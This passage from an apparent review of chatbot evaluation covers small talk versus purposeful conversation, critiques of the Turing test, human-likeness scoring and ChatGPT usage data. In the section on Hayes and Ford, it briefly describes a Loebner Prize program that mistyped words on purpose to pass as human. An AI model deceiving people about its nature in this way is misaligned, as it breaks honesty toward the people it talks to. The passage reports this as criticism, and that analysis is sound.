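An open conversation does not remove all context. The human conversations in the Meena study were between Google employees, and Jones and Bergen's students attended the same university. Jones and Bergen's interrogators also had a clear purpose, which both partners knew, and still mostly made small talk. Giving people a purpose is evidently not enough to produce varied talk if small talk seems a reasonable way to achieve that purpose.

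Small talk also depends on context. Victoria University of Wellington's *Small talk* describes a manager, Hana, going over some jobs with her assistant, Beth. After dealing with a cancelled briefing, Hana welcomes Beth back and asks where she went on holiday. The question helps mark the end of one part of their conversation, and Hana can ask it because she knows Beth has been away. Even strangers at a bus stop can see that they are both passing the time until the bus comes.

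Skantze and Doğruöz accept this point, and it changed their view of the tests. In their earlier paper, they had suggested renaming open-domain chatbots "small talk chatbots". By 2023 they thought that name was wrong too, because real small talk depends on common ground. They suggest that chats between paid workers and chatbots may be a distinct kind of speech event that has no name yet. If so, a high score may not even show that a chatbot is good at small talk outside the test.

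### Finding a purpose along the way

The argument also assumes that participants won't create a context for themselves, but people often do. Two strangers who start with only "Hi" could be planning a business ten minutes later. Archer and colleagues stress that talk both shapes and is shaped by its context, and Clark describes common ground as growing with each utterance.

In the trial with Blender, the tester also held similar conversations with a person who didn't know in advance what kind each would be, and a sentence or two was enough to establish a purpose. When the tester said they had a decision to make, the person replied, "Tell me what's on your mind." When the tester offered to explain how to cook something, the person asked for a vegetarian dish and offered to get pen and paper. However, the tester had been instructed to pursue a purpose and the partner to cooperate. The trial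 therefore shows that strangers can take up a purpose when someone proposes it, but not that anyone would propose one in an open conversation.

Repeated meetings might help. In *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025) asked 32 Hungarian university students to chat in English with Meta's BlenderBot on three consecutive days. The students were to introduce themselves, get to know the chatbot and talk about whatever they liked. The average conversation grew from 344 words on the first day to 439 on the second and third. On each of the later days, eight or nine students opened by referring to an earlier conversation. A few went beyond getting acquainted, and one opened the second day by asking for a pancake recipe.

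But common ground accumulates only if both partners keep track of it. One student reminded BlenderBot that it disliked snakes. It replied that it loved them and kept several as pets, then contradicted itself about whether it lived in an apartment, and finally said it was not a fan of snakes. The student ended the chat without saying goodbye. Dombi and colleagues found that students often left abruptly after such failures. They did not classify the conversations by speech event or include a human partner for comparison, so the study cannot show how much variety people would have produced with each other over three days. The results do suggest that an open conversation can be narrow partly because the chatbot is a poor partner, not only because the instructions are vague.

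### One general assistant or many specialised agents

Skantze and Doğruöz doubted that one agent could ever be aware of enough context to converse well in every situation, so they recommended building many agents for specific contexts. One of their examples was CICERO, which plays at the level of a human expert in Diplomacy, a board game that involves negotiating and sometimes bluffing. They recognised that developers could describe a context in a language model's prompt, but thought this had "technical limits".

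Developers have mostly built general-purpose models rather than context-specific agents, and they supply the context at the time of use through written instructions, documents and saved memories of earlier chats. The persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's experiment is a small example of how much instructions can do. The recommendation has held up poorly as engineering advice. Many context-specific agents now exist, but a lot of them are the same model with different instructions.

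Users of a general assistant also bring their own context. Someone who opens one to write a letter to a landlord has a purpose before typing, and their first message makes it common ground. The paradox therefore applies much better to paid participants told to chat than to general systems. Skantze and Doğruöz saw part of this in early 2023, when they noticed that ChatGPT worked as an assistant but wouldn't name a favourite sport. They concluded that it perhaps shouldn't count as an open-domain chatbot.

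Giving a model more context does not always create common ground. By Clark's definition, both partners must have the information and be able to tell that the other has it. Skantze and Doğruöz point out that users cannot rely on a chatbot's persona prompt if they have never seen it. Nor can they rely on a saved memory that they have forgotten or never knew about. In *Building Common Ground in Dialogue*, Anikina, Leippert and Ostermann distinguish static grounding, in which a system draws on external data that it treats as given, from dynamic grounding, in which the partners establish what they share through clarification and negotiation. Their survey found that researchers still often overlook common ground when they compare language models.

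Skantze and Doğruöz's advice on testing has held up better than their advice on engineering. They recommend saying which contexts a system is meant for and testing it in those contexts, which is just as sensible for a general assistant with many uses. Their example of a librarian suggests checking whether the assistant asks about the user's situation. When a student asks for information, a good librarian may ask whether it is for homework and what grade the student is in. If testers put all those details in the prompt, they won't find out whether the assistant would have asked.

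## The case that sounding human is not the same as conversing well

A tester could fully describe the librarian's desk, the student and the homework and still ask judges which librarian was human. Some critics object to that question, arguing that a chatbot can converse well without sounding human, and that some traits that make it sound human also make it worse to talk to.

### Beaks, feathers and con artists

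Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, urged AI researchers to give up Turing's game as a goal. Because the judge has to name one partner as the machine, a program must seem more human than a real person who is trying just as hard to seem human. It therefore has to manage the impression it makes and hide any talent that people lack. One Loebner Prize-winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford concluded that the game calls for "an artificial con artist". The game can also penalise people for their expertise, as when Loebner judges took a Shakespeare expert for a computer.

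Hayes and Ford argue mainly by analogy with flight. Early inventors gave their machines beaks and flapping wings, which made sense while nobody knew which features of a bird mattered. According to Hayes and Ford, progress came when engineers stopped copying birds and set functional goals. The Wright brothers worked on lift, stability and power-to-weight ratio separately, using box kites and launch catapults. Aircraft can now fly at three times the speed of sound but cannot land on a branch. Hayes and Ford expected useful programs to have similarly uneven abilities, and thought a truly human-like one would be "nearly useless".

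The analogy with flight fits calculation better than conversation. Passengers don't need a plane to behave like a bird, but a chatbot's partner is a person, who expects relevant answers and some effort to clear up misunderstandings. A chatbot therefore needs some human habits to converse well. It is hard to find out which ones, and developers can't learn this from a verdict of "human".

Hayes and Ford also objected that the test can detect only complete success, and *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* makes the same objection. Recent tests have largely overcome this problem, since win rates like Jones and Bergen's can show partial progress. Hayes and Ford's charge of circularity is harder to answer. If testers claim to measure "human conversational competence" but can define it only as whatever passes the test, nobody knows what a higher score is progress towards.

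### French's Seagull Test

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify a machine as flying only if they can never tell it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses all fail the test. French accepted that anything that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but thought failing it proved nothing, because the test detects only intelligence "as practiced by a human being".

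To show how much the test demands, French proposed "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations people have without being aware of them. The interrogator might ask for a rating from 0 to 10 of "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Most people would find the first awful and the second sweet, perhaps because it reminds them of "snugly" and "cuddly". The interrogator puts the questions to a sample of people beforehand, then picks as the human the partner whose answers are closer to their average. French thought this would expose even a being identical to us except for having eyes on its knees, since it would have experienced bicycles and crowded hallways differently. The being would then fail the test because of a difference that nobody thinks is essential to intelligence.

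French predicted that no computer could pass the Turing test without having experienced the world as people do. Turney (2001) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a program could find suitable answers from statistics about text. Turney's program looked for words that occurred together across 350 million web pages. A rejoinder, *Why Co-Occurrence Information Alone Is Not Sufficient to Answer Subcognitive Questions*, showed that the program failed even on simple subcognitive questions.

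Language models, which learn largely from text, have since passed for human in five-minute tests, so French was wrong about tests of that sort. However, Jones and Bergen's interrogators had no polled answers to compare with the machine's, and an interrogator who did might still identify it. The seagull argument holds either way, because it concerns what a failure means. If developers treat every difference from a person as a fault, they will spend their effort on closer imitation. French still held this view in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), where he recommended computers that interact with people over computers that imitate them.

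### What the Alexa Prize organisers measured instead

Venkatesh and colleagues applied similar reasoning to chatbots built for social conversation. Their point that a chatbot with so much stored knowledge need not answer like a person resembles French's point about helicopters, and GenericBot later showed that their worry about safe, empty replies was justified. Their objection that judges try to expose the machine applies only when judges are asked to identify it. A judge asked to choose the better conversation partner can compare a chatbot with a person without trying to work out which is the machine.

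In place of the test, the organisers combined user ratings with several other measures. For coherence, annotators marked replies that were wrong, irrelevant or inappropriate in hundreds of thousands of exchanges:

Response error rate = number of incoherent responses / total number of utterances

They measured engagement by conversation length, depth by the average number of consecutive turns on one topic, and breadth by the range of topics and topical words.

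These measures can also mislead. A long run of turns on one topic may mean that the chatbot wouldn't change the subject, and a long conversation may mean that the user had to keep rephrasing, though Venkatesh and colleagues checked a sample of conversations and thought the second problem was negligible. Their case for measuring depth still relies partly on a comparison with humans: people usually go deeper into a topic, so a chatbot that does the same "may sound more natural". They checked the measures against users' ratings, so in practice a good conversation was one that users liked.

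### How brevity and typos raise the score

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, worked out which habits separated people from AI systems in 557 of Jones and Bergen's games. They had GPT-5 pick the human in each game and give reasons, then condensed its 2,735 reasons into 32 statements about how someone writes. GPT-5 next rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on every statement, and a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting one of two outcomes, learned how much weight each rating deserved. The 16 statements with the largest weights make up the final score:

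Human-likeness score = (weight 1 × rating 1) + … + (weight 16 × rating 16) − 2.662

A score above zero means the writer is more likely a person than an AI system. This formula classified 77% of the conversations correctly. The table gives half of the weights and shows how one extra rating point changes the odds that the writer is human if the other ratings stay the same.

| What the writer does | Weight | Odds of being human multiplied by |
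|---|---|---|
| Keeps replies brief and casual | 1.37 | 3.95 |
| Makes small typos and punctuates unevenly | 0.71 | 2.03 |
| Writes in lowercase | 0.47 | 1.60 |
| Builds on the other person's message | 0.31 | 1.37 |
| Gets impatient and ends the chat quickly | 0.26 | 1.29 |
| Uses casual, playful humour | −0.31 | 0.73 |
| Asks natural follow-up questions | −0.43 | 0.65 |
| Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 | 0.48 |

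The weights raise a writer's score for being impatient and lower it for being funny or asking good follow-up questions. Few people would choose a conversation partner that way, although it is more sensible that the weights also give credit for building on the other person's message. Hasan and colleagues warn that the weights are not a universal measure of human-likeness. Some of the statements overlap, and some of the AI systems were following the persona prompt and may have overdone the jokes and slang. This caution somewhat helps the critics, because the weights describe how some students and online workers differed from a few particular programs, and they could change with the next program even if people talked exactly as before.

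Hasan and colleagues then used the score to train seven open models on simulated medical conversations, teaching them to prefer the more human-like of two versions. Afterward, 69 people played a doctor, chatted with two chatbots playing the same patient, and said which seemed more human. The trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model, had a win rate of 62%, compared with 54% for the original version and 34% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each rate pools a model's results against both of the others, so the eight-point gap between the two Qwen versions does not come from head-to-head comparisons alone.

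There is little sign that quality rose as well. The people playing doctors judged only which patient was more human-like, and the other checks were two tests of emotional intelligence. On one, EQ-Bench 3, the three smallest models gained between 4 and 13 points, but the four larger ones each lost up to 2.4 points. Qwen2.5-14B, which people had found more human after training, lost the most, though it improved very slightly on the other test. The training evidently did no great harm to these abilities, but neither test measures whether a chatbot is accurate or useful.

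### Where spoken chatbots gave themselves away

In speech, a system's voice can also reveal that it is a machine. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems from 2024 and 2025 that listen and reply aloud. Volunteers recorded conversations with them in English or Chinese, most lasting 20 to 60 seconds. In an online game, 397 people listened to these and other recordings and made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was human. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. None of the systems passed. The best result was for Kimi-K1.5 in English, which listeners judged human 31% of the time.

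To find out why, Li, Gao and colleagues had 36 graduate students rate the recordings on 18 dimensions, from machine-like to human-like. The systems came close to people in remembering what had been said, staying coherent and pronouncing words correctly. They did much worse in three other areas:

- **Delivery:** their rhythm and intonation were too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or audibly breathed.
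- **Emotion:** their wording conveyed less feeling than a person's, and their voices conveyed less still.
- **Manner:** they agreed, thanked and apologised too much, and spoke as if they were writing.

Fixing some of these faults would improve the conversation. Stressing the right word helps a listener follow, and a partner who praises every plan is no use to someone who wants an opinion. Other faults matter only if the goal is to imitate a human. On the scale for linguistic imprecision, precise, definite answers count as machine-like, while vagueness and self-correction count as human, so a voice assistant would lose points for giving the exact departure time of a train.

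The finding that no system passed is better supported than the explanation for it. Three experts reviewed the students' ratings and changed 29% of them, by an average of two points on the five-point scale. The experts knew which speakers were machines, which could easily have made those speakers sound more mechanical to them. Ratings of emotional wording and imprecision were among those they changed most often. Li, Gao and colleagues also report almost no correlation (0.05) between passing for human and scoring well on a test of reasoning, but this is weak evidence because it is based on only four systems.

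The voice clearly mattered, though. Listeners in the game took dialogues read by text-to-speech programs for human only 26% to 38% of the time, although some of the scripts were adapted from real conversations.

Human-likeness was probably a better guide to quality when chatbots often made no sense, because a reply that sounded more human was usually also a better reply. That would explain why Meena's sensibleness and specificity scores followed judgments of human-likeness so closely. Once chatbots are coherent, typos, brevity and breathing make up more of the remaining difference between them and people.

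### What people want from a chatbot

In *What Makes a Good Conversation?*, Leigh Clark, Doyle and colleagues (2019) interviewed 17 university students and staff. Participants first described what they valued in conversations with people, then considered the same qualities in a machine. Nearly all of these qualities took on a practical meaning. Trust became a matter of data security, and good listening meant not having to repeat a request. Common ground became personalisation, and one participant would have been "quite upset" to share common ground with a computer. Participants saw humour as a novelty and mostly saw no reason to befriend a tool. Clark and colleagues suggested treating talk with machines as "a new genre of conversation" with its own rules.

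However, the interviewees were mostly comfortable with technology, and their experience of talking to machines came from assistants like Siri and Alexa. Some could imagine a chatbot keeping a lonely person company, and many people have since turned to chatbots for companionship and advice. The interviews are therefore weaker evidence of what users want now than of people's ability to apply different standards to humans and machines.

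A larger body of evidence comes from people choosing between two chatbot replies. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured the tone of such replies with GPT-2, an early language model, by comparing how likely the same words are after "he said" or "she said" and after "it said":

HumT = log (probability after "he said" or "she said" / probability after "it said")

Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like the tone of a reply is, on a scale where "Hello!" scores above zero and a piece of computer code scores below it. They examined five collections of people's choices between replies, with more than 400,000 examples in total. In all five, the preferred replies had a less human-like tone on average. For greetings, the preferred replies were about 3% more human-like, but that difference was not statistically significant.

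The preference was consistent but small. Even in the collection with the largest gap, the preferred replies were only about 4% less human-like. The two replies also often came from different models, which confounds the comparison. A weak model might open with "No problem, I can help you with that!" and a stronger one with the answer, and people may have wanted the answer. Cheng and colleagues came closer to isolating tone when they trained one model to sound less human and compared it with the original on 500 prompts. Annotators preferred the retrained version for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, which is not a significant difference.

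The annotators' comments help to explain the near tie. Some liked the original because it was friendly and engaging. Others found the retrained version "less wordy" or disliked an AI saying sorry when it cannot feel anything, so averaging their preferences would obscure what each of them valued.

Tastes also vary between countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people from ten countries, who all knew they were talking to a chatbot. In the first, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes and then explained what had made it seem human or not. They most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and its speed (23%). Only 9% mentioned intelligence. Flow and understanding are good qualities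 in any conversation partner, so what users mean by "human-like" may overlap with conversation quality more than the HAL weights do.

The second experiment tested different versions of a chatbot on 2,400 people in six countries. The most human-like version had a name, used informal language and emojis, varied its response time, and showed warmth and interest in the user. On a five-point scale, people rated it 0.39 points more human-like than the plainest version, but no more intelligent or competent. This version often increased engagement but did not raise trust everywhere, and a design that helped in one country could have the opposite effect in another.

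The type of cue matters too. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), participants favoured human-like animated characters. But when a character took only 1.5 seconds to reply, adding a thinking gesture and a spoken filler made no significant difference to how participants saw it. The paper suggests natural cues for social uses and more neutral ones where users need to think critically about what they hear.

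A tester cannot take a high humanness score as a sign that people will like or trust a chatbot, though this evidence does not show that people generally dislike human-like chatbots.

### When imitation is the purpose

Some uses require a chatbot to behave like a person. Hasan and colleagues give the examples of role-play, communication training and practice patients. A doctor rehearsing how to break bad news needs a patient who may misunderstand, get upset or leave out something important. A chatbot that gave a clear and complete medical history would be easier to talk to, but worse practice. Simulated users, which are programs that play customers so developers can test a chatbot, also need to be realistic. If they are more patient and better at explaining themselves than real customers, the chatbot will seem better than it is.

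This is a good reply to the claim that a human-like program would be nearly useless. It also fits Hayes and Ford's own advice to start from a function, because the function here is imitation. But it supports a narrower standard than "sounds human". A practice patient has to resemble patients, and a cue taken from students texting strangers may not help with that. Even after training, most of the models in the HAL study had negative scores in their medical conversations, which Hasan and colleagues attribute to the difference between a consultation and a Turing test.

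Some of the cues carried over to conversations from a study of cancer communication. Hasan and colleagues applied their score to 146 of these, half with human patients and half with an AI patient, and the human patients scored clearly higher. However, the AI patient ran on GPT-3.5, a much older model that was probably easier to tell apart from a human. The score also does not measure whether a patient who seems more human gives doctors better practice.

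## What people talk about when they are only told to chat

Judges can only rate the conversations that participants have had. If an open instruction leads nearly everyone to make small talk, the judges compare small talk with small talk, whichever question they answer. In *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (July 2021), Doğruöz and Skantze measured how often this happened in one well-known evaluation, then tried a chatbot on other kinds of conversation. The first study is mostly about what people do when nobody gives them a reason to talk, so it has probably become less outdated than the chatbots have.

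### The talk that Meena's test produced

Google had released the transcripts from Meena's evaluation. Doğruöz and Skantze took the first 50 conversations between a worker and Meena, and the first 50 between two people. Two annotators independently gave each conversation a main speech event from Goldsmith and Baxter's list, and could add a second.

Both annotators labelled 44 of the 50 Meena conversations as mainly small talk. They agreed that one was mainly joking around and disagreed about three. The remaining two got no label because they resembled Turing tests. Of the 50 conversations between people, both annotators labelled 49 as mainly small talk.

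The human figure is the more informative one because the chatbot can't explain it. In the Meena conversations, workers might have stuck to easy subjects because they doubted a machine could manage anything else, or Meena's replies might have kept returning to hobbies and the weather. Neither explanation applies to two people, who can plan a trip or argue about politics if they want to, yet their conversations were, if anything, less varied than Meena's. The cause is probably something both sets of conversations had in common, and the obvious candidate is the instruction to chat with no topic or purpose.

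The lack of a purpose isn't the only possible explanation for the limited variety. Participants in both sets also typed to each other, began with a greeting, and stopped after a couple of dozen turns. Doğruöz and Skantze acknowledge that longer conversations might have produced more variety. But their second study makes length an unlikely explanation, because its conversations averaged 18 or 19 turns and the tester still covered apologies, recipes and requests for favours. The best test would be to give a second group a purpose and keep everything else the same, which they did not do.

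The labels are also fairly coarse. At least one annotator added "getting to know someone" as a second label to 30 of the human conversations and 14 of Meena's, so the people did somewhat more than make small talk. The annotators agreed on the main label for 94 of the 100 conversations, but high agreement is likely when almost every conversation belongs in one category. Two annotators who each applied the small talk label at random to 93% of the conversations would agree about 87% of the time.

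Sampling error matters less here. With 50 conversations in each set, the 95% confidence interval for the share of small talk is about 76% to 94% for Meena and about 90% to nearly 100% for people. Even if only 76% of the conversations were small talk, they would cover a narrow range of what people use conversation for.

The result also changes how to interpret Blender's 49%, because that comparison used the same collection of human conversations. Nobody classified the Blender conversations, but they had no set topic either, so the 49% is probably best read as a score for small talk.

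### Sixteen speech events with Blender

For the second study, Doğruöz and Skantze chose 16 speech events that two strangers could plausibly carry out by text, including complaining, making plans, breaking bad news and small talk. One tester held each kind of conversation twice, once with Blender and once with a person, and had to keep pursuing the speech event even if the replies made no sense. The human partner, who knew neither the tester nor the purpose of the study, was told to "erase" any memory of the earlier conversations, since Blender had none.

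Doğruöz and Skantze corrected the spelling and capitalisation so that formatting would not give either partner away. They then showed each pair of conversations to five of their ten judges and presented both partners as chatbots. The judges rated which conversation was more coherent, which partner sounded more human and which they would prefer for a long conversation. After Doğruöz and Skantze aligned the answers, the scale ran from −3 (definitely Blender) to 3 (definitely the person).

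The "decision-making" conversation about the 1,000 dollars shows what went wrong. When the tester asked for Blender's plan, it replied, "I think I'm going to buy a new video game", and asked what the tester did for fun. After the confusion over the cashier's check, the tester pointed out that they already had the cash. Blender answered, "That is very nice of you. Do you have any pets?" and mentioned a cat named Mittens. The human partner suggested "a fun vacation" or a longer-term investment and asked what the tester thought. When the tester objected that the sum was small for an investment, the partner said it depended on the investment, and the two went on to compare options.

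Other conversations broke down in similar ways. Blender agreed to do the tester's grocery shopping as a favour, then offered to take the tester to its favourite shop to pick things out. It said it would love to learn a soup recipe, asked several times for recipes it had already been offered, and finally said it did not want one.

The judges mostly favoured the person. The table shows mean ratings for five of the speech events and the average across all events except small talk.

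| Speech event | More coherent | Sounds more human | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking bad news | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Asking a favour | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Small talk | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Decision-making | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Persuading | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of the 15 events other than small talk | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Blender never did better than the human on average, and it did equally well only at persuading. Doğruöz and Skantze write that this is "in stark contrast" to the near tie in the earlier evaluation. They conclude that Blender seems to perform considerably worse when the conversation goes beyond small talk.

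### Blender also lost at small talk

Their own ratings do not support that conclusion. If the change of speech event explained the contrast with the 49%, Blender should have done about as well as the person in the small talk conversation and worse in the others. Instead, the judges preferred the person for small talk by 1.8 points, almost exactly the average for the other 15 events. The ratings for coherence and humanness follow the same pattern. Blender even did slightly better in the decision-making conversation than in small talk, although the decision-making transcript seems very unfavorable to it.

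Something other than the speech event must therefore account for at least part of the contrast, and the two evaluations differed in several ways:

- One tester held all 32 conversations and knew which partner was the chatbot. Expecting Blender to fail could have changed how the tester wrote, and its replies took about 30 seconds each.
- Each speech event had one conversation with each partner, so a single bad conversation could decide the result. Blender's developers had collected 100 conversations for each version.
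- One person, with instructions to cooperate, supplied the whole human side.
- Doğruöz and Skantze ran a version of Blender with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) instead of the largest, which has 9.4 billion. They expected the two to perform about equally well, based on the developers' results, so this may not have mattered much.
- The judges used a seven-point scale, while the earlier readers had to choose one side or the other.

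The difference in scale makes the small talk result look more decisive than it was. The five judges' median preference was 3 and their mean 1.8, so at least three of them gave the person the top score and the other two ratings added up to zero, meaning those two judges were either neutral or on opposite sides. In a forced choice, the person might have won only three or four of the five votes, and five coin tosses produce at least four heads nearly one time in five. The small talk result is therefore compatible with Blender's 49%, and the study is too small to show whether Blender was better or worse at small talk than at anything else. The scale also stops at 3, which could have hidden some of the difference between a moderately bad conversation and a terrible one.

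The transcripts are better evidence than the ratings, and they show why a weakness might stay hidden in an open conversation. Doğruöz and Skantze point out that people making small talk often jump between topics, and that a polite partner will overlook an occasional strange reply. A question about pets is normal in small talk but useless to someone trying to agree on a budget. They suggest that Blender may have learned mostly from text resembling small talk, or may have been unable to stick to a purpose for more than a few turns, but their study cannot separate these explanations.

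### How the mix of conversations changes the score

The first study would matter even if the second had never taken place, because an overall score is an average over whatever conversations people happen to have:

Overall score = (share of small talk × score in small talk) + (share of other events × score in other events)

Suppose judges choose a chatbot over a person 49% of the time in small talk but only 20% of the time in every other speech event. The 20% is invented for the example. If 88% of the test conversations are small talk, as in the Meena sample, its overall score is:

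0.88 × 49% + 0.12 × 20% = 45.5%, or about 46%

If the tester instead gives 16 speech events equal weight, small talk counts for only one of them:

(49% + 15 × 20%) / 16 = 21.8%, or about 22%

Both tests use the same chatbot. In the first, a weakness of 29 points in most kinds of conversation lowers the score by about three and a half points. The tester would need about 1,600 choices from judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small.

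The mix can also hide a strength. The table adds a second imaginary chatbot, which is as good as the first at small talk but wins 80% of the time at everything else.

| Share of small talk | Wins 20% elsewhere | Wins 80% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 98% (the human conversations) | 48% | 50% |
| 88% (the Meena conversations) | 46% | 53% |
| 6% (one event in 16) | 22% | 78% |

In an open conversation, these two very different chatbots would look much alike. How much each kind of conversation counted towards the score would depend on what people happened to talk about. Equal weights would be wrong too, since hardly anybody spends as much time breaking bad news as making small talk. A tester who wants a single score has to choose the weights, and it is sensible to base them on what people will use the chatbot for.

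### What Alexa's users made of an open invitation

Amazon's Alexa Prize offers a much larger sample of open conversations, from people at home instead of paid workers. *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling* (Bowden, Juraska and colleagues, 2019) describes SlugBot, a semifinalist in the 2018 competition. In August 2018 it had more than 10,000 conversations with users, who could talk about any topic for as long as they liked before giving a star rating. Half the conversations lasted less than two and a half minutes, and users said about three words at a time.

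SlugBot's four main activities were chatting about a topic, looking up information, telling stories, and playing verbal games such as "would you rather". The table shows the average rating of conversations that included each activity and the average time users spent on it.

| Activity | Average rating | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | 3.62 | 106 seconds |
| Games | 3.20 | 104 seconds |
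| Chit-chat about a topic | 3.12 | 102 seconds |
| Search and question answering | 3.01 | 45 seconds |

The ratings for storytelling and chit-chat differ by half a star. SlugBot averaged 3.09 overall, which was also about half a star below the 3.56 that the competition's winner averaged in the last week of that month. If the activities caused the differences in ratings, a developer could have gained about as much by changing the mix of activities as by building a winning system.

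The ratings don't clearly show how much users liked any one activity, because users rated whole conversations and most included more than one activity. People who were already enjoying themselves may also have stayed long enough to hear a story. Bowden and colleagues found that longer conversations received somewhat higher ratings, though the correlation was weak (0.18).

The conversations are also weak evidence of what people talk about when they can choose freely. SlugBot suggested topics like dinosaurs and comic books, and moved on to trivia or a game when it ran out of things to say. The activities varied because the developers had built several. The field study is still useful evidence that a chatbot's rating varies with the kind of conversation.

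In a follow-up laboratory study, SlugBot told 16 people it could talk about things they were interested in, but they could not work out what that covered. Some were disappointed when it could not make small talk about the weather, petrol prices or local concerts. One participant responded by keeping topic suggestions "more unambiguous and streamlined". Participants were happier with the games and stories, partly because they knew what to do next. So people may narrow an open conversation themselves when they do not know what their partner can handle. This would not explain why Google's volunteers made small talk with each other, but it could make conversations in a test with an unfamiliar chatbot even narrower.

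Bowden and colleagues took the low ratings for search to mean that people wanted more from a chatbot than "a talking encyclopedia", but they also suspected that SlugBot's search results were often irrelevant. The second explanation now seems more plausible, because looking things up has become one of the most common uses of chatbots.

### What people bring to an open chat box

An open invitation does not by itself produce small talk. ChatGPT gives its users an empty box and no instructions, and they mostly use it for practical purposes. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025 in *How People Use ChatGPT* and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. OpenAI's summary of the same research, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports that people were asking for information or advice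 in 49% of messages, wanted ChatGPT to do something in 40%, and were doing neither in 11%. Companionship was less common than its reputation suggests. De Vynck reports in *ChatGPT's most searched* that 1.9% of the conversations were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play, which includes treating the chatbot as a girlfriend.

Newer data do not change the overall picture. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people now use ChatGPT, and that practical guidance, writing and seeking information are still the leading uses. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI's global figures for a topic called self-expression, which combines greetings and chitchat, personal reflection, and games and role play. The whole topic accounts for 7.5% of messages, so greetings and chitchat must account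 for less. Some small talk may be classified under other topics, and OpenAI counts messages while Doğruöz and Skantze counted conversations. But differences in counting are unlikely to explain the gap between 7.5% and the 88% or 98% in the Meena evaluation.

These categories could be hiding other kinds of conversation besides small talk. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share in which users mainly expressed themselves grew from a few percent to about a fifth over three years. One of the researchers read 400 of these conversations and found that hardly any were purely expressive. People described their situation because they wanted help with it. One Nigerian user had paid an online seller who then stopped replying, and asked what to do. Another user, in India, described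 a long-distance relationship in detail before asking whether the age gap was acceptable there.

Those conversations would probably come under "talking about problems" on Goldsmith and Baxter's list. Each annotator chose small talk as the main label for all but a handful of the Meena conversations.

The figure of a fifth is also too high. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked their classifier against human labels, only 35% of the conversations it called expressive really were, and it caught 78% of the ones that were. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the true share is:

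20% × 0.35 / 0.78 = 9%

The Australian data look like an exception. Ma and colleagues studied 37,845 conversations from WildChat, a service that gave people free access to chatbots in return for permission to collect their conversations. Self-expression made up 17% of the conversations overall and 60% in June 2025. The people who seek out such a service are not typical ChatGPT users, and a change in who was using it could have caused the rise. Conversations classified as greetings and chitchat also averaged barely more than one turn, far fewer than the 14 or more in the conversations Google's workers produced.

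All of this evidence comes from ordinary use, and people who know they are taking part in a test might talk differently. The French government's chatbot arena partly addresses this concern, because it is an open evaluation and its conversations were not mostly small talk. Visitors type what they like, and the government collects their prompts and their preferences between models. *compar:IA* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 175,000 of these conversations, which found four main types: learning, seeking advice, generating content and retrieving information.

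The difference probably comes from people's reasons for taking part. Visitors to the arena chose to come and could try out a question they cared about. Google's workers had to complete a conversation but didn't need anything from it, and its volunteers were in much the same position. Arena visitors also have a tool to use, whereas participants in an open test of human-likeness usually have a stranger to get along with.

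This evidence supports the open-domain paradox for recruited participants, but not for chatbot users in general. However, the usage data make the problem worse for evaluation. If at most 7.5% of real use is small talk, the two imaginary chatbots should score about 22% and 78%, but the Meena mix of conversations would give them 46% and 53%.

One session may also be too short to show the range of things people eventually do with a chatbot. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated conversations, participants raised more diverse topics over time, including more sensitive ones such as health. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as in their first 28 days. This increase is less striking because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, a total that cannot fall.

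ChatGPT is also mainly an assistant, and the figures for it leave out apps that people open specifically for company. A test full of small talk could be reasonably close to real use of those apps, though it would still need some conversations in which the user has had a terrible day.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the speech-event test with a current language model. Blender's ratings don't predict how one would do, since people now use ChatGPT every day for the kind of purposeful conversation in which Blender lost track of what was being said. A current model might even do better in purposeful conversation than in small talk. A repeat could test this if it included enough small talk for a proper comparison.

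## How the choice of human partner and judge changes the result

Even with the right mix of conversations, a test's result depends on the people in it. Testers have to decide who supplies the human conversations, what to tell those people, and who judges the results. "Human level" is the score of particular people in particular conditions, so a chatbot may match one group but not another.

### The 21 people behind Meena's human score

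Adiwardana and colleagues based their human score of 86% on 100 two-person conversations among 21 volunteers from inside Google, who each took part in nine or ten on average. The volunteers all knew they were talking to a person. Five paid workers who had not taken part then labelled each turn, and the majority decided whether it made sense and was specific.

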